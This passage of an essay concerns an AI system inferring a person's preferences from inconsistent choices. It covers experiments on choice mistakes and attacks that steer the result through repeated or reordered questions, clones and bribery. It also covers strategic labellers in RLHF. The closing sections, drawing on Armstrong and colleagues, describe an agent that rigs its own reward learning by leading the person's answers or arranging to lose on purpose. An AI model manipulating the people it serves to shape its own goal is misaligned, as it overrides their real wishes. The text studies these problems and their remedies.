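| Weighted sum | Weights are probabilities | Weights are the strengths of her motives, or a convention |
| Borda | Estimates expected value when strengths of preference are missing | Finds a compromise between orderings |
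| Maximin | Protects her if the system follows the wrong candidate | Keeps any one candidate from faring too badly |
| Picking one candidate | Risks being wrong about her | Permissible |
| Asking her | Produces evidence, which may mislead | Settles the matter |

Maximin loses its main justification if no candidate can be wrong. A defender could still say that each candidate expresses something the person cares about, so none should lose too heavily. But candidates, unlike voters, have no claim to fair treatment.

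The two views differ most when she changes her answer. Suppose she names BCA on Monday and ABC on Thursday. If one candidate is right, and she names it half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, both answers count equally as evidence, so starting from equal probabilities, BCA and ABC end up at 40% each and CAB at 20%. B then has an expected utility of 0.6 and A has 0.5, so the system should give her B. If naming a candidate settles her preference, she has changed her mind, and the system should give her A.

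### The case for a true preference

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, gave inconsistent answers to Allais's gambles, then changed one of them and said he had "corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). Savage accepted that a preference, being subjective, cannot be wrong in the usual sense, but he thought it could be wrong in a subtler sense.

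Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, give an account of that subtler sense. On their account, the preferences that matter for a person's welfare are those she would have after full deliberation and without cognitive errors. They focus on retirement investment, which is unfamiliar and difficult for most people. An adviser who copied a client's first choices would copy her arithmetic mistakes too. To call them mistakes, the adviser needs some standard other than the choices.

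This standard need not exist as an ordering in her head. Benjamin and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who thinks economists can usefully attribute an underlying preference to someone without supposing that it exists. Hausman treats the underlying preference as an account of what matters most to her, which she can accept or dispute. His claim is too weak to support the hypothesis view, since she might accept any of several accounts.

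### The case against

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that choices can't reveal a true preference unless we add assumptions that are hard to justify. He imagines someone who can split a sum of money equally with a partner or keep all of it. This person always splits it to avoid guilt, but might be happier if someone else imposed the selfish division, leaving him with the money and no guilt. We can't find out by asking him to choose between deciding for himself and having the selfish division imposed, because he would be responsible for that choice too.

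The example applies directly to a system that acts on someone's behalf. The record of that person's choices shows what she chooses when she is responsible for the result, but the system may relieve her of that responsibility. Even a perfectly consistent record would not show which outcome is better for her when the system is responsible.

Bernheim also points out that some people may choose by following a procedure, without pursuing any objective. Someone who works through a checklist can choose so consistently that they seem to be pursuing a goal. If the procedure leads to circular choices, there may be no goal that it failed to serve. Bernheim instead bases welfare on choice itself, as in his work with Rangel. He adds that deferring to people's choices might lead to better government, even if those choices are imperfect guides to their wellbeing.

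Many psychologists go further and hold that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People's apparent preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After a difficult choice, people tend to value what they chose more and what they rejected less. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference influences how it forms.

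These findings are compatible with people having real preferences that their answers reflect, since an unreliable instrument can still measure something real. In the studies that Kanwal and Tran review, choosing changes preferences most when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. A person may well form her preference about an unfamiliar investment as she answers, but already have a settled wish not to be poor in old age. The construction view is therefore most plausible for the close comparisons where candidates tend to disagree.

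### Many ideal versions of one person

Suppose the right preference is the one she would have under ideal conditions. She could have more facts, more time, better arguments or more experience of the options, and these improvements may lead to different preferences. A familiar philosophical objection is that she couldn't have every relevant experience at once. Someone who knows city life well can't also know what village life is like for someone who has never left the village.

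Benjamin and colleagues accept that deliberation has many dimensions, and describe different experiments as approaching the ideal in different ways. Their review of earlier work suggests that these approaches don't always lead to the same result. In a 1968 study, business executives discussed the principles of decision theory with the experimenter for about half an hour, and most of their choices then followed those principles. In a 1974 study, participants read one argument for the independence condition of expected utility theory and one against it, and rated the one against it as more convincing. Writing down reasons helps people with ordinary mathematics problems but can make them worse at problems that need a sudden insight, and at choices that depend on feeling.

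A partial improvement may lead away from the ideal. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this but assume that choices made under better conditions are better guides.

For the circular record, one way of idealising the person might lead to ABC and another to BCA. To call either ranking her true preference, we would need a reason to prefer one kind of reflection. She might supply that reason herself, for instance if she trusts her judgement more after sleep than after an argument. But her views about how to reflect could also conflict, which would raise the same question about them. The objection depends on how often reasonable methods disagree in practice, since having many methods wouldn't matter if they all led to ABC.

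### Whether people treat their inconsistencies as mistakes

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this with 110 people, mostly students, in three steps:

1. The participants saw abstract rules, including transitivity, and said whether they wanted each rule to choose for them or would rather choose for themselves.
2. They chose between gambles that had led people to break these rules in earlier studies.
3. Anyone who had selected a rule and then broken it saw the rule and the choices together, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

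Any of these decisions could determine what participants were paid. About 85% of them selected each rule, while only about 10% selected its opposite, which Nielsen and Rehbeck included to check that people weren't agreeing to everything. Those who selected a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left both alone in 37%. For transitivity, they changed their choices in 66% of 41 cases and dropped the rule in only 5%.

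Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. Their online follow-up with 500 people gives some reason to doubt this. It tested only the independence condition, and participants changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, but they changed them to fit its opposite equally often. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. Some participants may therefore have revised their choices because they deferred to whatever rule was on the screen.

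Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 came back two to four weeks later to do it again. The researchers didn't show students any rules in either session. They showed them pairs of choices that presented the same decision in two ways, and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. If a student's choices formed a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the researchers offered the student the chance to rank the options.

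The students who took part twice changed their choices in 46% of the inconsistent pairs, but in only 1.9% of the consistent pairs that the researchers included as a check. They accepted the offer to rank the options in 73% of 591 circles. Over the two sessions, circles fell from 38.1% of the number possible to 5.3%. But some students chose differently after passing up a safe investment than when that investment had never been on offer, and this kind of inconsistency was about as common at the end as at the start.

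Before the students made their choices in the first session, the researchers had also described a game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Of the students who took part twice, 54% said they could imagine feeling that way. So the students generally did not see circular preferences as absurd, yet most gave up their own when they had the chance.

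### Later replications

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. They found only two of the six rules for which people were reliably more likely to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. These were transitivity and the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed.

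Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these rules online with 451 new participants. People who had selected and broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is clear, but the corresponding figure in the original laboratory data was 71%.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design because they suspected that it favoured the rules. They left out the opposite rules because these might have made the real ones look better by comparison. In the main experiment, they also let participants see what both gambles would pay in the same event, and had each participant review all their choices under a rule at once.

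They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. For transitivity, the figure was 73%, but it dropped to 43% when they followed Nielsen and Rehbeck in excluding people who hadn't selected the rule at the start.

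Much of the disagreement therefore comes from whom the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures cover people who want to be transitive, most of whom regard their circles as errors. Herweg and colleagues' figures include people who never wanted to be transitive, some of whom may simply have left everything as it was. An AI system shouldn't assume that a person wants her circle repaired, but it can ask her whether she wants to be transitive.

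### Discovering a preference or making one

A revised choice is good evidence that the person no longer stands by her earlier one, but it doesn't show whether the earlier choice misreported a preference she already had. Benjamin and colleagues asked some students why they had changed inconsistent choices. In 46% of cases the students said they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for the rule, because they interpret the second as a sign that students had come to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, the second reply means that the experiment helped create the preference.

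They also looked for signs that the students were uncovering something stable. If so, a student's final choices in the two sessions should match. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, agreement between the sessions was 72.5% for first choices and 77.7% for final ones. The increase suggests some movement towards a common ordering, but a preference that students formed in the first session and kept would also produce an increase.

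The increase is also small compared with the decline in circles. Almost all the circles disappeared, but more than a fifth of final choices still differed between sessions. People evidently found it much easier to become consistent than to reach the same result twice. A person with the circular record who gladly replaces her circle with ABC today might therefore have replaced it with BCA last week.

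Both views still allow the system to act on a revision. If she withdraws "C over A" after seeing the circle, ABC becomes the only candidate that fits her remaining answers, which is a reason to follow it whether she remembered what she wanted or only then decided.

### Telling mistakes from real conflicts

One record can contain both slips and conflicts that the person would defend. Herweg and colleagues give an example of three gambles that a person can have good reason to prefer in a circle. The labels here match those in the circular record.

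| Gamble | Event 1 (40%) | Event 2 (30%) | Event 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €9 | €9 | €9 |
| C | €14 | €14 | €3 |

Suppose she hates to learn that the other gamble would have paid much more. She picks A over B, because with B she might get €9 and miss out on €24. She picks B over C, because with C she might get €3 and miss €9. She picks C over A, because with A she might get €5 and miss €14. In an earlier experiment with the same gambles at different stakes, 21% of 100 people made this same cycle of choices.

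If avoiding regret matters to her, none of the three answers is a mistake. Taking A when B was the alternative is a different experience from taking A when C was, so her answers don't contradict one another and the system shouldn't correct any of them. But the system still can't infer from them what she would want if offered all three, or if she never learned how the rejected gambles turned out.

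The system could try to identify mistakes by making the decision easier and seeing which inconsistencies disappear, but this test isn't conclusive. When Herweg and colleagues showed what both gambles would pay in each event, 52% of participants at least once chose the gamble with the worse overall spread of payments. When they listed each gamble's payments from lowest to highest, nobody did. The simpler list may have prevented a mistake, but it also hid the event-by-event comparisons that give rise to regret.

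An inconsistency that survives reflection isn't necessarily a real conflict either. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to correct violations of complicated rules because they don't notice them. People may also be tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where participants paid a dollar to choose for themselves, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. And when students in the Cornell study declined to rank the options in a circle, their most common reason, in 46% of cases, was that they didn't know what they preferred. That could mean they had a real conflict or hadn't thought about it for long enough.

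Her reasons are more informative if the system can check them against her other choices. If she explains the circle by regret, she should make similar circles with other gambles where regret would affect her choices in the same way, and fewer when she won't learn how the gamble she turned down came out. If she says she misread a number, she should choose differently when she sees it again, and the rest of her choices should look normal. The system can also ask again on another day with the options in a different order. If the circle was a mistake, she should correct it the same way each time. If her correction changes with the order, the questions are probably shaping her preference.

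The system will often remain unsure which kind of inconsistency it faces. Until the person says more, it can still choose by giving each candidate a positive probability and taking the option with the highest expected utility. This is a reasonable gamble if one of the candidates is right. The choice is permissible even if none is, because if every candidate ranked some other option higher, that option would have a higher weighted sum.

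Once she has answered, the system has to take a side. In the Monday and Thursday example, giving her B makes sense only if she is reporting a fixed preference and may have got it wrong. If the system has found no sign of a mistake, it has little basis for overruling her Thursday answer. It could tell her that she answered differently on Monday, and then follow whichever answer she keeps.

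## Steering the result through data, questions and listed options

Somebody has to decide which questions to ask the person, in what order and about which options, before the system can follow her answers. The decision may fall to a travel company that runs the assistant and earns more from holiday A than from B or C. The company has a reason to want a record that leads the system to A.

The candidates can't vote strategically, so anyone who wants to manipulate the choice has to work through the people who answer, the questions they're asked, or the lists of options and candidates. The AI system can also influence the answers through its actions.

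### When people supply the rankings

Suppose that u1, u2 and u3 are the rankings of three people who share an assistant, which adds up Borda scores and settles ties in favour of C. If all three are honest, A, B and C tie at five points and C wins, which the first person ranks last. If the first person pretends to prefer B to A, B wins with six points. This is a better result for the first person, who ranks B second.

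A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this is very hard to achieve. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states their theorem, no rule has all five of these properties:

- It works for every combination of complete and transitive rankings.
- It always selects a single winner.
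- At least three options can win.
- It has no dictator, a voter who always gets a result they like at least as well as any other that could win.
- It is strategy-proof.

The theorem matters when several people's rankings feed into one system, as in a family or among the workers who compare AI responses for training. It does not apply to the candidates, because they submit nothing. It is also harmless when only one person answers, because if she knows she wants A, she can say so and get it without cheating anyone.

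Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two options. So is choosing the median favourite when the options lie on a line, such as thermostat settings, and people like a setting less the further it is from their favourite. Someone whose favourite is above the median gains nothing by naming a higher setting, and naming one below the median can only move the result further from their favourite.

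Another way is to use chance. In 1977 Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules in which a single voter's ballot determines the result and rules in which only two options can ever win. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) notes that if the rule must also never select an option when everyone prefers another, only lotteries over dictatorships remain. The one that treats all voters alike is random dictatorship, which draws a voter with equal chances and selects that voter's favourite. A ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and then voting honestly gets the voter their favourite option.

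According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), this characterisation depends on voters having no ties in their rankings. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends Gibbard's conclusion to rules that draw a set of options, if voters judge a set by its conditional expected utility, so letting a rule return several winners doesn't necessarily help.

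Drawing a candidate at random works like drawing a voter at random, but it gives much less protection against steering when applied to one person's record.

### Asking the same question twice

Suppose the travel company has the assistant ask the person about A and B a second time. She picks A again, and the system counts both answers. ABC and CAB still contradict one answer each, but BCA now contradicts two, so it is no longer tied with them.

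| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under u1 (ABC) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Value under u3 (CAB) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Borda score | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest value | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The weighted sum, Borda and maximin all choose A. Before the extra question, the weighted sum and Borda gave a three-way tie, and maximin chose D. A random draw between the candidates now selects A half the time instead of a third. Repeating the question about B and C instead makes B win, and repeating the one about C and A makes C win. The company can therefore make any of these three holidays win by choosing which question to repeat, without anyone lying.

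Changing the rule doesn't prevent this, because the system applies the rule only after listing the candidates. But the attack can backfire. If the person picks B the second time, BCA contradicts only one answer and every other ordering contradicts at least two, so B wins. The company could then keep asking and stop when the count favors the result it wants.

A repeated answer can be evidence. If she answers correctly 80% of the time and her errors are independent, two matching answers about the same pair of options are right about 94% of the time, assuming either option was equally likely to be better. If she just remembers what she said a minute ago, the second answer adds no evidence. But even if her errors are independent, the company has repeated only the question whose answer it likes. If it had repeated all three questions and got the same answers, the tie would have returned.

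The simplest defence is to count each distinct question once, but this can throw away a lot of information. In the earlier record of thirty answers, with majorities of nine to one, nine to one and six to four, ABC was the clear winner. If the system keeps only the majority answer to each question, the answers form a circle again and the result is a three-way tie.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects simplify their data in this way, reducing people's answers about a pair of responses to a majority label before fitting a reward model. In an idealised setting, the model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A, B and C would each win one, so they would tie.

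A better defence is to score each ordering by the share of answers it contradicts on each question, added up across the questions. Two matching answers then count the same as one, so the company's extra question has no effect. In the record of thirty answers, ABC contradicts 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 of the answers to the three questions. ABC still wins because its total is 0.8, while BCA and CAB each total 1.4. George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, score rankings by such shares. But one hasty answer about a pair then has as much influence as ten careful answers about another.

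The company could also disguise the repetition by asking about B and A′, the same holiday as A with a smaller room. If the system treats A′ as belonging next to A in any sensible ordering, the answer "A′ over B" counts against BCA just as a repeated answer would. So the system has to recognise near-duplicate questions and group them.

The assistant can also steer the result by leaving out a question. If it never asks her to compare B and C, CAB is the only ordering that contradicts none of her answers, and C wins. George and Dimitrakakis prove that when majorities are close, leaving out a single voter can exactly reverse the best-fitting ranking. They also prove that if errors in the shares add up to at most ε, the resulting ranking fits the true shares at most ε worse than the best one does. This guarantee is useful for a group, because fit measures how far the voters agree with the ranking.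 It doesn't help the person with the circular record, because her three candidate orderings fit equally well and lead to different holidays.

Fixing the list of questions before she answers any is more reliable. If the assistant must ask about every pair equally often, on a schedule that doesn't depend on her answers, the company can't choose which pair to repeat. The system can then use the repeated answers as evidence, though it should still discount those she probably gave from memory.

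### The last option wins

A company that controls the order of the questions can steer the result without repeating any of them. Suppose the assistant asks the person to choose between two holidays, then between the winner and the third, and books her final choice. Her answers match those in the circular record.

| First question | Second question | Booking |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? She picks A | A or C? She picks C | C |
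| B or C? She picks B | B or A? She picks A | A |
| C or A? She picks C | C or B? She picks B | B |

The option introduced last always wins. Her answers look consistent because the assistant never asks the third question, whose answer would complete the cycle. In the first row, the record contains "A over B" and "C over A", and only the ranking CAB fits both. The unanimity relation, the weighted sum, Borda, maximin and the random draw therefore all select C.

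Voting theorists call the order of the options an agenda. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) gives efficient methods for finding an agenda that makes a chosen option win, if such an agenda exists and the voters answer sincerely. When voters compare options in pairs, as here, an option that would beat every other wins wherever it appears. In the successive procedure, where voters accept or reject options one at a time, such an option is certain to win only if it is in one of the last two places. An assistant that says "take this one or keep looking" may therefore be easier to steer than one that compares pairs.

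The order of the questions can even leave the person with something she has no reason to want. Suppose the fee in A⁻ is too small to change her choice between A and B. The assistant asks her to choose between C and A, then C and B, then B and A⁻. She picks C, then B, then A⁻, and pays the fee, as in the money pump. The earlier rule against accepting an option that ranks below one already turned down would prevent this, as long as the assistant knows she would always rather avoid the fee.

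Asking about every pair before acting exposes the circle, but it takes more questions. Three options need three questions instead of two, and ten need 45 instead of nine. Putting the options in random order is a defence that needs fewer questions. An option that beats all the others still wins. In the circular record, each option is equally likely to come last, which produces the fair lottery.

The assistant could also show her all the options together. This prevents the company from gaining from a sequence of paired choices, although an option's position on the page may still affect what she picks.

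### When labellers misreport

Everyone answered honestly in the last two attacks, but labellers, the workers who compare AI responses for training, may give false answers to steer the trained system towards what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each labeller receives a fixed set of comparisons and values responses by a weighted sum of known features. The developer wants a policy that maximises the labellers' average value, but a labeller may answer as though they had different weights.

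In their example, one labeller cares only about the first of two features, and the other cares only about the second. Response a has half a unit of each feature, while response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

| | First labeller | Second labeller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, a method that maximises total value selects a. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, response a appears to be worth nothing to them. Its apparent total falls to 0.5, and the method selects b. The first labeller gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

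With k labellers, any method that prevents all such manipulation (a strategy-proof method) achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average value, however much data it has. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the voting theorem. A method that always follows one labeller does badly if the others want the opposite, and a method that always chooses between the same two responses does badly if both are nearly worthless.

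Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much weight each labeller gives to every feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across the labellers.
3. Choose the policy whose value is highest in the worst case that the margins of error allow.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose three labellers give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the third reports 9 instead, the average rises from about 0.53 to 3.23, but the median stays at 0.5.

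Let d be the number of features and n the number of comparisons each labeller makes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantees are

most a labeller can gain by lying = κ × √(d/n)

largest shortfall from the best policy = √(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n)

Here κ is larger when a labeller's comparisons provide little information about some policy the system could adopt. κ* measures the same thing for the best policy only, using the labeller whose comparisons are least informative. More comparisons reduce the incentive to lie. The shortfall disappears only if the number of labellers, k, grows large and the number of comparisons each one makes, n, grows faster than k².

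These guarantees don't contradict the 1/k limit, because they add the assumption that the system can adjust each feature on average without restricting what it can do with the others. Each feature then resembles a separate vote. The assumption is a strong one for language models, since a more detailed response, for example, is usually longer.

The guarantees also cover only the labellers. The model leaves out whoever selects the comparisons, although that choice determines κ. For the circular record, taking medians wouldn't undo the effect of the repeated question, because once BCA has dropped out, the median of A's two remaining values is 0.75, higher than any other option's median.

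Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary pooled feedback in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. In their model, the trained system repeatedly chooses between two responses. If labellers always pick the response they like better, pooled training gives everyone the same expected value as letting a randomly drawn labeller make each choice. A labeller who answers falsely can then only help the response they like less.

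The two results are compatible. The first labeller in the example gains by exaggerating because the method estimates how strongly each labeller feels, whereas a vote between two responses records only which one they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the mix of choices is the same in use as in training. If the system instead selects one response from many, standard reward learning ranks them by Borda count, and labellers can have the same reason to lie as the first person sharing the assistant.

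Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can also yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total welfare, for instance when most people mildly favour something that a few strongly oppose. They found only limited welfare losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, where such extreme conflicts didn't arise.

Their proof requires the designer to fix each person's chance of selection before anyone reports a preference. The random draw between candidates breaks this condition because the person's answers determine which candidates are listed. One repeated answer reduces the chance of drawing BCA from a third to zero.

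### Extra options and altered records

Companies can also influence the choice by adding options. Under Borda, adding the near-duplicate A′ is enough to put A ahead of B and C. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, distinguish two levels of protection against this. The weaker, independence of clones, requires that adding a near-duplicate never changes whether its group wins or whether any option outside the group wins. The stronger, composition consistency, also requires the rule to pick the right member of the winning group.

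They illustrate the difference with twelve voters.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

If a2 isn't on the ballot, a1 wins with five first places. Adding a2 takes two of them away, and b wins with four. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those voters' next choices, so a1 wins either way. This rule is independent of clones, but it still picks the wrong clone, because nine of the twelve voters prefer a2 to a1.

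Berker and colleagues show how to give the stronger protection to any rule that treats options alike. The modified rule treats each group of clones as one option, finds the winning group, and then applies the original rule within it. In the running example, this restores Borda's tie between A, B and C, which assigning smaller sizes to A and A′ did not. But the method recognises clones only if every candidate ranks them next to each other. A company could get around it by designing A′ so that one candidate places D between A and A′.

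Someone with access to the record could change it directly. Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, study an attacker who pays to change or delete rankings so that a target ordering fits the resulting set. An efficient algorithm can plan the attack if the target only has to stay within a fixed number of pairwise disagreements with those rankings, but the problem is computationally hard for several kinds of bribery if the target has to fit better than every other ordering.

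One of their examples shows why the harder task is less straightforward. Three rankings are ABC, two are ACB and one is CBA. ABC and ACB tie with five disagreements each, and the attacker wants ACB to win. Deleting CBA, the ranking furthest from ACB, makes ABC win, with two disagreements against ACB's three. Deleting one of the ABC rankings makes ACB win, with four disagreements against ABC's five.

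This gives a designer some reason to accept only the best-fitting orderings as candidates, rather than all those within some tolerance. The benefit is small for short records, because computational hardness only matters when there are many options or rankings. In the circular record, an attacker can see at once that deleting "C over A" leaves ABC as the only candidate. Letting the person inspect her record would protect her better, since she could notice a missing answer.

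### How the rules compare

The table shows five attacks on the running example, with the candidates' utilities kept on their original scale. The repeated question is "A or B?". For question order, the assistant asks about A and B, then about A and C, and stops. The clone is A′, and the duplicate candidate is a second copy of u1. The extreme candidate is either u4, which ranks D last, or u5, which ranks D first. Deference here means the person sees all the options together and picks one.

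Every rule that works from the record fails against the first two attacks, so the assistant has to guard against them in how it collects answers. Deference resists all five attacks, but it requires her time, and whoever draws up the list still decides what she can choose from.

| Rule | Repeated question | Question order | Clone of an option | Duplicate candidate | Extreme candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
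| Unanimity | Fails: A now ranks above B and D | Fails: only CAB fits, so C ranks first | Resists: other comparisons stay the same | Resists: a copy adds no disagreement | Partly resists: u5 only removes agreement, such as ranking the even lottery above D |
| Weighted sum | Fails: A has the highest total | Fails: only u3 counts, so C wins | Resists: other totals stay the same | Fails: u1 counts twice, so A wins | Partly resists: a small weight limits the effect, but can still break a tie |
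| Borda | Fails: A has the highest score | Fails: C is first in the only ranking | Fails: A gains points by beating A′ | Fails: A gets u1's points twice | Partly resists: the size of the numbers has no effect, but the ranking adds points |
| Maximin | Fails: A replaces D | Fails: C is best under the only candidate | Resists: other lowest values stay the same | Resists: a copy leaves every minimum unchanged | Fails: u4 rules out D, and u5 makes D win |
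| Random candidate | Fails: A's chance rises to one half | Fails: the draw has only one candidate | Resists: no candidate ranks A′ first | Fails: A's chance rises to one half | Partly resists: it matters only if drawn |
| Deference | Resists: she can still pick any option | Resists: she doesn't choose in pairs | Resists: she can ignore A′ | Resists: she doesn't use the list of candidates | Resists: she doesn't use the list of candidates |

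## When the AI can influence what it learns

Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. She will oppose it if an AI system introduces it as a way for lazy people to cheat, and favour it if the system introduces it as a way for efficient people to optimise. The system can predict both reactions, so when it chooses a description it also chooses her preference. A small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives some idea of how much wording can matter. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing, but their average ratings differed by 17.7 points. The difference was statistically significant for only one pair.

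Ties make steering easier. When A, B and C tie under equal weights, moving any weight from u2 to u1 puts A ahead. In the earlier record of thirty answers, where ABC was the clear winner, someone would have to reverse four answers to put BCA ahead. Ties also make steering harder to detect, because the system can defend any of the three candidates as faithful, and an auditor who checks the result against the record will find nothing wrong.

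Armstrong's own proposal is to estimate how her view would develop in futures where the system doesn't influence her unduly, and to use the average. He admits he hasn't solved the critical problem of defining those futures. Averaging can also give the system a reason to influence her. Suppose she would give avoiding liposuction a weight of 0 in half of those futures and 10 in the other half. The system then uses a weight of 5, although she will end up at 0 or 10. If she also wants the system's goal to match her own, the system has a reason to push her towards 5.

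### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem precisely for an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. Here, the candidates are reward functions. After a complete history h of actions and observations, the learning process gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h). Its conclusion, e(h), is the average of the reward functions weighted by those probabilities. The agent follows a policy π.

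expected conclusion = Σ over h of P(h | π) × e(h)

The process is riggable if this sum depends on π, and unriggable if every policy gives the same sum, whatever has happened so far.

A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that the right reward function depends only on which world μ the agent is in, and the agent's experience merely helps it work out which world that is:

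P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer she gets from the first parent she asks.

- If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. The process is uninfluenceable.
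- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because she has an even chance of each career whichever parent she asks. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, her choice of parent decides her career.
- If her mother will certainly say banker and her father will certainly say doctor, the process is riggable. She picks her career by picking a parent.

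Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The probability is still one half that the agent will be rewarded for a white win and one half that it will be rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

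### Accepting a loss in order to steer

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the banker's reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both. In the third case, asking the mother yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the agent asks the mother. But asking the father scores higher under either function alone, by 10 to 9 under the banker function and by 1 to 0 under the doctor function.

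Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a loss of this kind. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept one.

The circular record can create the same incentive, even though no candidate offers more than the others. Suppose the system scores its choice by the average of the candidates that remain. A leading question would make the person settle on ABC, but it would also delay the booking, which lowers the score by 0.1 under every candidate. If the system chooses A immediately, it scores 0.5. If it asks the question first, only u1 remains and A scores 0.9. So the system asks, although choosing A immediately would have been better under each of u1, u2 and u3. Leading her to BCA or CAB would raise the score by the same amount. If B and C were often sold out, the system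 would have a further reason to prefer ABC, because its favourite, A, would be the easiest to book.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid. An agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. To ask a parent, the agent had to walk to them, and the father was closer. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared an agent that adopted the first answer it heard with one that pursued whatever the mother would have said, whether or not it asked her. The table gives each agent's reward under the correct reward function.

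| What the parents would say | Adopts the first answer | Pursues the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent that adopts answers already knew what the mother would say, but it went to her anyway because only hearing her answer would settle its reward function. In the second row, it knew that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoided both and went for the money. Its reward function still gave "banker" half the weight, so it earned 4.9 as measured by that function. In the third row, it asked the father because he was closer, and was wrong about the mother's answer half the time.

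### What she would have said otherwise

The second agent uses what Armstrong and colleagues call a counterfactual method, which they explain with an envelope. An agent can't influence its goal if it is told to pursue the one that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, but it can write the goal itself if it is told to pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now. The remedy is to tell it to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but the message isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

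A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by fixing a default policy and defining the right reward function as the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy.

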